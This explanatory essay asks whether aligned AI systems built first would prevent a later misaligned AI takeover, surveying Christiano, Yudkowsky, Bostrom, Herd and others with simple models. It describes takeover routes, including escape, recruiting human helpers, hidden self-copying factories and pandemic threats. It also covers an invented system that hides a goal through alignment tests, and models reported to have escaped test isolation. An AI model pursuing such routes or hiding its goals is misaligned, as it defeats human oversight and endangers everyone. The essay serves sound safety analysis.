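# Whether a world already transformed by aligned AI leaves room for a late misaligned takeover

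## The claim and the timing it depends on

In a misaligned takeover, an AI system with goals nobody intended gains lasting control over humanity's future. Most writing about the danger concerns the first AI systems strong enough to attempt one, but those systems might do what people intend. Suppose one developer builds such systems while several others, some of them less careful, are months behind. Eventually one of the others builds a misaligned system of the same strength. By then the first developer's systems have been at work for some time, and people disagree about how much that head start would reduce the risk of a takeover.

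Optimists think early aligned systems will have removed most of the weaknesses a takeover would need to exploit, by repairing software, guarding infrastructure, and improving public health and institutions. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) describes aligned systems consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned one might have used to grow explosively.

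Pessimists answer that attackers would still have advantages over defenders, that some defences take years to install, and that a late misaligned system may differ from anything the defenders prepared for. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that an AI that is safe only because it is weak will not stop another developer from destroying the world "six months later".

These labels apply only to this dispute, since Christiano is not an optimist about AI in general. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. Yudkowsky questions the premise because he doubts that anyone will have strong aligned systems in time. They also disagree about what the leading developer has to achieve with a head start. Yudkowsky thinks it must prevent everyone else from building unaligned AI through a single very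 large intervention, which he calls a "pivotal act". Christiano thinks many smaller contributions could greatly reduce the risk without any one of them being decisive.

### The terms of the dispute

An aligned AI is a system that reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. That last condition matters here because a developer whose systems behave well only under observation has no head start, though it may believe it does. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used a looser definition, under which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do.

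The leader is the developer, with its AI systems, that first reaches a given level of capability. Its systems are assumed to be aligned. A late entrant is a developer, or its AI system, that reaches the same level later, and the worry is that its system is misaligned. Lead time is the time between when the leader reaches that level and when the first late entrant does.

The word "first" is important in that definition. A late entrant can develop its own system, steal the leader's, or train a model on the leader's outputs, and the quickest route sets the lead time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when to release powerful models, assumes that each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, so the rates add up. If two independent routes would each take a year on average, the first success comes after an average of 6 months.

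One common way for others to catch up is through an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its safeguards can be removed. Once such a model reaches a given level of ability, the leader no longer has a lead at that level, and nobody can recall the copies. Current leads are short. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry found much the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) measured a lag of 93 days on general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

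One reason a late entrant might be careless is that an aligned system can take more time or money to build, or perform worse, than one built without that care. This difference is often called the alignment tax. It also affects the leader, who loses some lead time to alignment work. A developer that would have been 8 months ahead but spends 2 months on alignment is only 6 months ahead.

Hardening means making the world harder to attack in advance, for example by fixing software flaws or cleaning indoor air. It is close to societal adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the expected harm once a given AI capability has spread to a given extent. Hardening time is the time needed to design, build and install a defence widely enough to work. For software, the last part of that time, from the publication of a fix to its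 installation on users' machines, is called the patch gap.

A defence can be in place on time and still fail, so the offence-defence balance matters as well as speed. This balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. If a defence costs a billion dollars and an attacker can get round it for a thousand, deploying it early helps little.

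### Takeover and misuse

In misuse, a person directs an obedient model to do harm, whereas in a misaligned takeover the system acts on goals that no person gave it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI. It also allows for mixtures, such as a misaligned system recruiting a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own parameters.

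Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that aligned general-purpose AI would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A leader with perfectly aligned systems could therefore spend its lead time dealing with criminals who use those same systems.

Most of the measured evidence on head starts concerns misuse, and the usual measure is how soon a criminal or a state gets a good model. Some of this evidence also applies to takeover. For example, fixing a vulnerability in a power grid's software helps against both human and AI attackers. The attackers' aims and habits carry over less well. A ransom gang wants money and hopes to stay out of prison, whereas a misaligned system might hide its abilities for as long as that helps it. Or, as the essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar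 world* points out, it might gamble on a takeover with poor odds because it expects to be shut down anyway.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. She says her argument does not cover AI takeover, where she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation will help. People have long experience with dangerous tools reaching dangerous people, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

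There is a little evidence of models going beyond what anyone had asked of them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes models that got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and the episode was very far from a takeover.

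### When a defence arrives in time

A defence is ready in time if its hardening time is shorter than the lead time. This assumes that work on the defence begins when the leader reaches the relevant capability.

Suppose the leader has a 6-month lead and there are two defences, with hardening times that are invented but not absurd. The first is a fix for a flaw in some widely used software. The leader's systems find the flaw and the vendor publishes the fix in the first month, and users need another 2 months to install it. The hardening time is 3 months, so the fix is in place 3 months before the late entrant arrives. The second defence is a programme to refit buildings with better ventilation and filters to protect against airborne disease, which takes 60 months. When the late entrant arrives after 6 months, the programme still has 54 months to run, and some buildings remain exposed for all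 of that time.

A world exposed for 54 months would not necessarily be defeated, because the late entrant may have no use for a pandemic, or other defences may cover the gap. The software fix doesn't make anyone safe either, since it removes one vulnerability among very many. The timing has to be compared separately for each defence, because a world can have some ready early and others years late.

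Defensive work can also start before the leader reaches the dangerous level. Toner notes that better forecasts of specific dangerous capabilities, and modest delays in their spread, give defenders more time. If builders had begun the refit 54 months before the leader reached that level, they would finish just as the late entrant appeared. Starting early works only for defences that people can build without the leader's AI, such as ventilation, and not for repairs to flaws that only the leader's systems can find.

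Real lead times and hardening times are uncertain, and a comparison of averages hides this. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders, who receive a model early, finish deploying a protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the model's public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders complete deployment, λ is the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access window in years. In one of Commey's cases, deployment takes 2 years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need 3 months on average (λ = 4), and the window lasts a year. The chance of success is about 11 percent. An endless window would barely improve it, because the formula then reduces to its first fraction, which equals one ninth. With a window this long, the chance depends almost entirely on how fast defenders deploy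 compared with how fast adversaries catch up.

The same formula applies to the software fix from the earlier example. With an average hardening time of 3 months (μ = 4), an average lead of 6 months (λ = 2) and no scheduled release, the chance of being in time is 4/6, or two in three. So a defence that takes half as long as the lead, on average, still comes too late a third of the time. For the 60-month refit the formula gives 1 in 11, which is surely too high, because it allows a small chance that a five-year building programme finishes within weeks. The adversaries in Commey's model are also human organisations, and the model does not account for protections that turn out not to work.

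Defenders have to keep finishing repairs on time, because the late entrant keeps improving. If the lead stays at 6 months, then in month 12 the late entrant reaches the level the leader had in month 6 and can find any flaw the leader's systems could find at that level. Defenders need to have repaired those flaws by then. A 3-month repair cycle keeps up for as long as the lead lasts. If the lead shrinks to 2 months, each round of repairs finishes a month late.

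An explanatory chart in OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to automated software repair, shows the same thing with three curves: the ability of the best models, the ability of widely available models, and the defence that organisations have actually deployed. The defenders' margin is the space between deployed defence and the widely available models. A better model in a laboratory adds nothing to that margin until somebody deploys it for defence. OpenAI drew the curves as an illustration, not from measurements, and notes that keeping pace takes continuous effort. Security professionals seem to agree, saying "We're going to be doing this forever" to Tucker (2026) in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*.

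AI may shorten both the time hardening takes and the lead, because it can find flaws, write repairs and design vaccines faster than people can, and it can also help a late entrant catch up. If it halves both, the order of events does not change: the software fix takes 1.5 months against a lead of 3, and the refit takes 30 months, which leaves 27 months of exposure. The order can change if the lead shrinks faster than the hardening time. If the lead falls from 6 months to 2 and software installation stays as slow as before, the 3-month fix arrives a month late. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research will accelerate itself and leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to new problems. Hardening that depends on construction crews, clinical trials or legislatures would probably speed up least.

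### What needs hardening, and what could count as evidence

Software and infrastructure, physical security, health and institutions all need hardening. Software and infrastructure get the most attention because a misaligned system begins on computers and can reach other computers immediately. Toner suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and building the abilities of the best models into common defensive software before attackers have similar models. Physical security matters because a system would have to seize power stations, data centres, weapons and laboratories, or persuade someone to hand them over, before it could do much outside a computer. Health matters because an engineered pandemic could disable the people who would otherwise resist. Toner, who claims no expertise in the subject, mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines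 and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. Institutions such as governments, armies, banks and companies have to notice an attack, agree on what it is, and refuse to give a system power even if it asks politely. Their hardening time is hard to estimate because nobody can say when the work is done.

No one has yet seen an aligned leader prepare the world for a misaligned late entrant, so the available evidence is partial. Arguments and simple models can identify which quantities matter but not their values, and Commey describes his own baseline figures as illustrative. A detailed scenario can test whether one course of events is coherent, though many others are possible. Controlled tests give real measurements under artificial conditions. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the institute warns against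 drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. Defenders who received strong models early worked with the delays of real organisations, but their opponents were mostly human. Engineers can measure how well a filter cleans the air in a room, but this doesn't show how many buildings will install one. Historical head starts can be studied from beginning to end, although all the rivals were human.

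## Arguments that early aligned systems use up the openings

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that early aligned systems will not save anyone, because any system weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop other developers from building dangerous ones. He supposes that two years after one developer has an AI able to destroy the world, five others will have one too. He thinks that stopping those five would take roughly the power to destroy every graphics processor on Earth, the chips on which AI runs. (He offers this as a mild overestimate, not a recommendation.) A system that powerful could also kill everyone, so its developer would have to align it correctly on the first serious attempt.

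A leader whose strong systems are aligned has already solved the harder half of this problem. The remaining claim is that it must then stop everyone else from building strong systems, because one lethal system anywhere is enough. Whether that is true depends on how vulnerable the world is when the lethal system appears. Yudkowsky seems to assume that the world would be about as vulnerable six months later as it was before, while Christiano thinks it would be very different.

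### What Christiano expects to happen first

Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that before anyone has an AI system that can overpower humanity with molecular machines, there will have been systems that could do something slightly less impressive. His reason is that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hold back. He expects self-improvement to be gradual too, since an AI that improves AI will mostly do research as human researchers do. By the time a system can overpower humanity, he argues, its predecessors will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or transformed human research and development.

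Only the second outcome is reassuring, and gradual progress alone does not guarantee it. That outcome also depends on the leader's systems being aligned. Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano thinks AI will probably take years to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, but he sees a real chance that it takes months. A leader that is a few months ahead might not have transformed much before the late entrant arrived.

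Christiano expects aligned systems to speed up alignment research in the time available. He thinks an AI that can double the pace of AI research can also greatly accelerate alignment work. If that work makes alignment easy, even a careless developer may build an aligned system, and the late entrant would no longer be a threat. Christiano admits that faster research does not eliminate the problem, and a careless developer still has to use the results. People also have to be able to tell good AI-produced alignment research from bad. Yudkowsky doubts that they can, while Christiano says that in almost every field checking work is much easier than producing it.

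Christiano also expects aligned systems to demonstrate the danger convincingly, so that governments and other developers take more care. This looks like the weakest part of the reply. In his list of agreements with Yudkowsky, he himself says there will probably be no strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI systems already pose a substantial risk each year. Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond unproductively, and the COVID pandemic made him even less confident that it would respond well. Better evidence from trustworthy AI systems could change this, but he gives no particular reason to think it would.

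### Free energy

Christiano expects aligned systems to use up "free energy", meaning advantages that nobody has yet taken and that a new system could seize quickly. Christiano does not list any, but unpatched software, idle computers and unfilled markets are obvious examples.

Suppose a late entrant's system runs on 10,000 chips and could break into another million idle, poorly secured ones. Taking them would multiply its computing power by 101, and it could use the extra power to improve itself and break into more. If aligned systems have already secured 99 percent of those million chips or rented them out, the late entrant can gain only 10,000, which doubles its computing power.

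Much the same argument applies to unfilled markets. The first system that can do an accountant's job for pennies an hour could earn a fortune and spend it on more chips. A later one would have to compete with aligned systems already charging pennies, and might earn little more than the cost of its electricity.

If defenders fix 99 of the 100 software flaws that let intruders into a power grid's control system, an intruder can still use the last one. Using up 99 percent of the free energy therefore helps a great deal against slow accumulation but perhaps very little against a break-in. Simple models of bug-finding address whether defenders can find the last flaw before an attacker does.

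A transformed world also contains new things that a late misaligned system could seize and use, such as automated laboratories, robot factories and AI-controlled weapons. None of these exist in quantity before the transformation. Christiano himself thinks AI might go from only doing research to controlling robots everywhere in less than a year. Aligned systems would have to guard this new equipment as fast as they built it.

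He also concedes that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. So using up free energy has to stop a late entrant from becoming that powerful, because it offers little protection afterwards.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Aligned systems would not have to use up every opening if they could compete successfully for the rest. Christiano makes a general version of this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with aligned AI and similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. For example, if the unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and put the money in its users' account. The influence has to be flexible,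 as money is, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. So the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

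Suppose aligned systems and the people they serve hold 99 units of the world's resources when a late entrant appears with 1 unit, and both sides double their holdings every year. After ten years the aligned side has 101,376 units and the late entrant has 1,024, which is still 1 percent of the total. To increase its share, the entrant would need a strategy that the aligned side cannot or will not copy.

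Christiano admits many exceptions, and some weaken this example much more than others. One is that people care about things besides their influence over the distant future. If they put only a tenth of their resources into competing for it, they have 9.9 units against the late entrant's 1, and the late entrant's share rises to about 9 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which is right if people set aside nine tenths once and invest the remaining tenth as heavily as the late entrant invests its unit. If they instead consume half of each year's growth, their holdings grow by 50 percent a year while the late entrant's double, and the late entrant catches up in about 16 years.

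Other exceptions would also slow the aligned side down. AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, such as profit, than for goals such as people being glad in fifty years' time. Simple goals are also easier to coordinate around. Copies of one misaligned system might agree on everything, whereas the 99 units belong to thousands of companies and nearly 200 governments, some of which want the others to fail. The late entrant may therefore never face all 99 units.

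The exceptions that matter most for a takeover come from human vulnerabilities. People need air, food and freedom from plague, and an AI may need none of them. A late entrant with 1 percent of the world's resources could threaten to release an engineered disease, and people could not make the same threat in return, because the AI could not catch the disease. (Machines also have weaknesses, such as their dependence on electricity and chip factories.) People are also open to persuasion. An aligned AI that does what its users want will act differently if someone changes what they want, and some causes are easier to argue for than others. In these cases a small share of resources could be enough to do enormous damage, so people could be at risk even if aligned systems held most of the world's resources.

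Threats are a problem for the assumption even between equals. The mathematical argument behind it requires one side's gain to be the other's loss, and one commenter on Christiano's post built a small game that doesn't meet this condition. Two players, A and B, take turns choosing whether to press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives the presser a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that both sides lose everything. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. Both players value their own victory at 3, but A values B's victory at 2 while B values A's at 0.

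A moves first and knows that B will press the button if it gets a turn, because a 60 percent chance of victory beats a 50 percent chance. For A, pressing is worth 1.8, passing is worth 1.2 (a 60 percent chance of B's victory), and surrendering is worth 2. A has the same options as B, but it surrenders because it minds the disaster more than losing. People might well value life under a misaligned AI at far less than 2, though. If the value is below 1.8, A copies B's strategy and presses the button itself, which creates a 40 percent chance that everyone loses.

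Wei Dai, who debated the post with Christiano at length, objected that an aligned AI that respects its users' wishes may also respect their mistakes, and so compete badly against an AI that has no users. Christiano answered that he had in mind broader requests than starting a car company. A user could ask for influence that stays under the user's control and let the AI choose the best way to get it. This answer is reasonable for money and computers, but it is harder to apply to a surprise attack, because the aligned side cannot strike first at an enemy it has not found.

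In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that even after people have solved alignment, good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that favour growth and power for their own sake. A civilisation that wants beauty or an end to suffering has to devote resources to them that a locust-like rival could use to grow. This threat is slower than a late entrant's coup, and having aligned systems first would not remove it.

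### Putting aligned systems to work

Even if early AI systems are aligned, people still have to use them to prevent a later takeover. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which any runner's mistake can kill everyone. He hopes that cautious developers and governments will together be strong enough to contain incautious ones. Part of his answer is "defensive deployment", in which cautious developers hold back an AI system while it might cause a catastrophe, then deploy it urgently once they are confident it is safe. Widespread safe systems would find and patch security holes, and would make it harder for misaligned ones to earn money or win allies.

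Karnofsky also wants governments to monitor for dangerous projects and, if things become dire, to stop them, perhaps by cyberattack. He does not expect markets alone to produce the whole effort. Even if a safe system took only 10 percent more work than a dangerous one, he would find that nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip the extra work. He thinks it plausible that attackers will have such an advantage that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones, although this is not his default guess.

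Carlsmith explains in more detail how developers might use AI labour for safety. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI does research that makes AI more capable, which speeds up the research. In the other, safe AI does alignment research, tests for danger and strengthens the world's defences, which lets people safely use more capable AI for the next round. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. He suggests that AI could prove mathematically that code is secure, watch for rogue AI activity, block attempts to manipulate people, and develop cheap diagnostic tests for disease. Like Christiano, he expects many such improvements to add up. He doubts that simply having safe AI compete in the economy is the best use of safety effort.

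Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can do a great deal for safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. If developers are willing to slow down only briefly, he thinks this may be the best place to do it, because a month there would produce far more safety work than a month earlier. But the range may not exist, or developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit. He also worries that AI systems might sabotage the safety work and that people might not be able to tell whether the work is any good. A leading developer with truly aligned systems can stop worrying about sabotage, but its staff could still miss errors in well-meant research.

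### Active shields

The idea of using a technological lead to prepare for dangerous latecomers predates this debate by decades. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is about nanotechnology, in which tiny machines he calls assemblers build things atom by atom. Some assemblers could copy themselves, and Drexler feared that somebody would release a self-copying machine that destroyed life on Earth. He expected a "leading force" to get assemblers first and "trailing forces" to follow. He proposed that the leader use the interval to build "active shields", automated defences that would seek out dangerous replicators as white blood cells seek out germs.

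Drexler acknowledged that dangerous replicators would become possible before any defence did, because engineers would need assemblers to build the shields. Replicators would also be much simpler to design than shields, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He suggested giving the public restricted assemblers that make only approved products, along with thumb-sized sealed laboratories that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. The leader could also destroy the records of how it made its first assemblers. Drexler called these delaying tactics and expected independent development to succeed eventually.

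He was still optimistic, partly because he calculated that if automated engineers work a million times faster than human ones, a one-year lead gives them time to do a million years' worth of human engineering. He also expected self-copying machines to make the hardware abundant. But a trailing force with equally fast engineers can do the same amount of work in the following year, and it has something simpler to design.

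Drexler had other reasons for confidence. He noted that immune systems and police forces often succeed because defenders fight on home ground with stockpiles and allies. Unlike Christiano, he also assumed that if the outcome of an arms race looked doubtful, the leading force would probably use its temporary military superiority to ensure that no opponent caught up. The shields would then have to deal only with attacks that could be prepared in secret. This is closer to Yudkowsky's pivotal act than to Christiano's many small contributions, because much of the safety comes from suppressing serious rivals.

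The best-known critic of the shields was Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Writing in Wired (2000), he warned that a shield for the biosphere could develop "autoimmune problems" and attack the biosphere itself. He also argued that shields against robotics and genetic engineering could not be ready in time, and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous research instead. In Nanotechnology Now (2004), John Robert Marlow argued that a defence that must act instantly leaves no time for a person to check that the attack is real, so people would be handing weapons of mass destruction to software that might be mistaken or malicious.

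Drexler anticipated some of this. He imagined a missile shield that would fire only at massed launches and could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's, so no general could use it to attack. This design limits deliberate misuse but does little about malfunction. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* later revived the idea as "multipolar active shields", with many defenders instead of a single leading force. Spreading power among many defenders makes a tyrant less likely but brings back the coordination problem that the owners of the 99 units had.

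### Permission, effort and blind spots

Alignment would answer part of Joy's objection, since an aligned shield would not try to attack anything it shouldn't. But people outside the leader's company would have to take the company's word that the shield was aligned. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good artificial general intelligences would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them with the powers they need. To find a misaligned system hiding in a rented data centre, for example, a defender might have to search other people's computers and shut some of them down. A law-abiding developer would not want its AI to do that without permission, so an aligned AI would refrain, even against a late entrant willing to act without permission.

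Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would prevent a misaligned takeover, and thinks the feasible options are all extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building misaligned systems, let friendly ones act without human correction, or build a defence on a massive scale. Christiano has more faith in ordinary politics. He says existing governments would see a company with overwhelming power as a threat and respond strongly. Governments can already authorise searches and seizures, so they could grant such powers to the defenders. The defence would then depend on how quickly governments act, and Christiano does not think they respond very well to new dangers.

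The arithmetic of the 99 units also assumes that aligned systems spend their time on security, but their owners may prefer to have them write advertisements or design better aircraft. Each owner pays the full cost of hardening and shares the benefit with everyone else. Companies still do some hardening to protect themselves from theft, but that gives them no particular reason to prepare for a misaligned AI that tries to seize their laboratories.

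Yudkowsky would add that defenders cannot close openings they cannot foresee. In his standard example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a tiny factory. Defenders can guard against this route now that he has published it, but he offers it only as a lower bound and expects a much stronger mind to think of something better.

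This objection is weaker against a leader that really is ahead. If its systems reached the late entrant's level six months earlier, they have had six months to look for the same openings. Drexler wanted engineers to run both sides of the arms race in sealed laboratories, and a leader could likewise have some of its aligned systems attack what the others had built. Such exercises can reveal only the attacks that the leader's own systems can think of, so they would not protect against a late entrant that had overtaken the leader or learned to think very differently.

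## Arguments about whether attack keeps its advantage

A leader whose systems search hard for openings still has to close them. Pessimists think attackers have advantages that a head start does not remove. They argue that an attacker needs only one opening, can ignore the law, can prepare where nobody is looking, and has an easier job if it only wants to destroy. Optimists have an answer to each point, though some answers are much better than others.

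### One open route

The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* proposes a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. In its example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. A country with flawless banking software and a vaccine for every disease could still lose this way.

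A takeover is harder to prevent when there are many routes to it. If there are ten routes and defenders have a 95 percent chance of closing each one in time, they have only about a 60 percent chance of closing all ten.

The best reply is that an attacker has to get through every step of its route, while defenders need to stop it only once. The AI in the example has to escape, find a willing helper, get control of the weapon, fire it and frighten people into obeying. If defenders have an even chance of stopping it at each of these five steps, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time.

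The essay calls this layered approach a "Swiss cheese" defence, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. Its example is an invented logistics system, LogiCore-7, which passes its alignment tests despite having a hidden goal and starts copying itself into other systems. Separate monitoring software detects the unusual network traffic and extra computing, and people isolate the system before it spreads further. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show that real monitoring would catch such a system.

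The 3 percent figure also depends on the steps being independent and the attacker getting only one attempt. A system that controlled the monitoring software could get past several layers at once. A system that could hide after each failure and try 50 times would have about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So layers work best when a failed attempt exposes the attacker and defenders can then shut down every copy of it.

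### Law and consent

Aligned systems have to obey the law, as their owners do, but a late entrant's system may break it. It could copy itself onto any server it can break into and hire helpers with stolen money. This also means that aligned systems can't use up every opportunity for profit, because they can fill every lawful market but can't compete for the profits of theft.

A defending AI's authority to act depends on whom it works for. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a private security company's AI could protect its clients' systems but would have few rights over anyone else's. A police AI could go further, but only on its own state's territory and only after somebody had broken a law. If a system gained power entirely through lawful persuasion, the police would have no grounds to stop it. An army's AI could act abroad, but it would risk starting a war.

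Defenders can get money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities without stealing or hiding. The late entrant's crimes also give the police grounds to act, and each theft leaves a victim who may report it. Even the late entrant's owner might permit a shutdown if convinced that the system is dangerous. These advantages help against an attacker that builds up its power over years, but they help little against an attack that is over before anyone can get a warrant.

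### Destruction and protection

A bridge may take a year to build, and a bomb can destroy it in a second. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether destroying could become so much easier than building that no society could survive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

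A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments there could not confiscate all the glass and metal, and could not keep the method secret for long because other physicists would rediscover it. Among billions of people, hundreds might each destroy a city.

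Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop of more than 50 percent in world economic output lasting over a decade.

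Developing protective technology first can help, and Bostrom recommends it. A vulnerability closes when people can afford enough protection to keep the damage tolerable. But he allows that for some weapons, protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or destruction may keep its advantage even when technology is about as good as it can get. He thinks nuclear weapons may be such a case. Against a weapon like that, a 60-year lead would be no more useful for developing protection than a 6-month lead.

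Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is more hopeful, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, cities have almost no defence against nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945.

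Defense is sometimes easier than attack. A commenter on Tabarrok's post cites public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network. Many people assumed it was impossible until its invention in the 1970s, and online commerce now depends on it. The commenter adds that without it, the internet would be much smaller and might still look mostly safe, because people would keep their valuables off it. So the balance between attack and defense can change greatly while the level of damage stays steady.

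*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that the balance will be badly upset with the "peak oil" predictions of the early 2000s that civilisation would collapse. Oil did become expensive, but high prices also encouraged people to find more of it and use less. In the same way, successful attacks should encourage spending on defence. This is much more reassuring about crime, where a bank that loses money can buy better locks, than about a takeover, because people may not survive the first one to learn from it.

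The better reply to the claim that attack keeps its advantage is that a takeover requires more than destruction. To keep control, a misaligned system would need electricity, chips, and people or robots to maintain them. An attack that wrecked the power grid might disable the attacker too, so the system would need its own robots and factories before attacking. An engineered disease is the worrying exception, since it could kill people and leave the machines intact.

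### Preparing out of sight

Needing factories would be less of an obstacle for a system that could build them in secret. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that a system could use secrecy to defeat a world full of aligned ones. He expects the first artificial general intelligences to follow their owners' orders, but he doubts that the owners will order a pivotal act, which would probably require hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then watching the whole world for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners may not have the nerve to try it. More and more people would then control systems that can repeatedly make themselves more capable. Eventually somebody would tell one to hide, improve itself and take over.

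Herd thinks better network security would not be enough, because an attacking AI could avoid the network. It could build factories that copy themselves, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and use them to become more intelligent and develop new weapons until one was good enough. He compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, played only once with a growing number of players. He thinks whoever attacks first probably wins. The AI in Herd's scenario is obeying an order, but a misaligned late entrant could follow the same plan without one.

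One of several objections from commenters was that the argument contradicts itself. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and remain dominant, a pivotal act must be feasible, since the attack would be one. If a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker cannot stop someone else's AI from displacing it later. The reply was that a pivotal act might be feasible but so dangerous that people put it off, and then a worse person carries it out. This resolves the contradiction, but it also means that a leader with a head start could prevent the disaster and fails only because it is unwilling to act.

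Another commenter doubted that attack has such a large advantage outside biotechnology. Others hope owners will show restraint, because each would have a superhuman adviser to warn that a race to strike first ends badly, and because each new power would add to the alliance that an aggressor has to face. Herd notes that the nuclear standoff has held so far, though with only nine countries. Such restraint depends on owners who listen to advice and fear retaliation, but a misaligned system in hiding may have no owner to advise and no known location to retaliate against.

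The threat from a hidden factory depends largely on how fast it grows. A factory that starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's industry and doubles every six months, while everyone else's industry doubles every year, would need about 13 years to catch up. Throughout that time it would have to hide more and more mining, electricity use and waste heat. If it doubled every month, it would catch up in a little over a year. Aligned systems that reached the same level earlier should be able to grow just as fast in the open, if the strategy-stealing assumption holds. But the attacker wouldn't need to catch up if it found a weapon that nobody could defend against, so Herd's argument depends heavily on destruction being easier than protection.

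After the discussion, Herd still thought none of the suggestions would work. He believed people might survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of such systems, and he hoped those governments would agree to stop anyone from building more.

### When both sides search harder

Attackers may lose an advantage they have today if both sides get better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model invasions and software attacks in which attackers and defenders increase their investments together. In these models, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

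In a small example of their invasion model, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from each side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends all of its soldiers to one crossing, meets 100 defenders, loses 200 soldiers and gets 800 through. With 2,000 each, it attacks at two crossings and gets 1,200 through. With 5,000 each, it attacks at five crossings, meets 500 defenders at each and gets nobody through.

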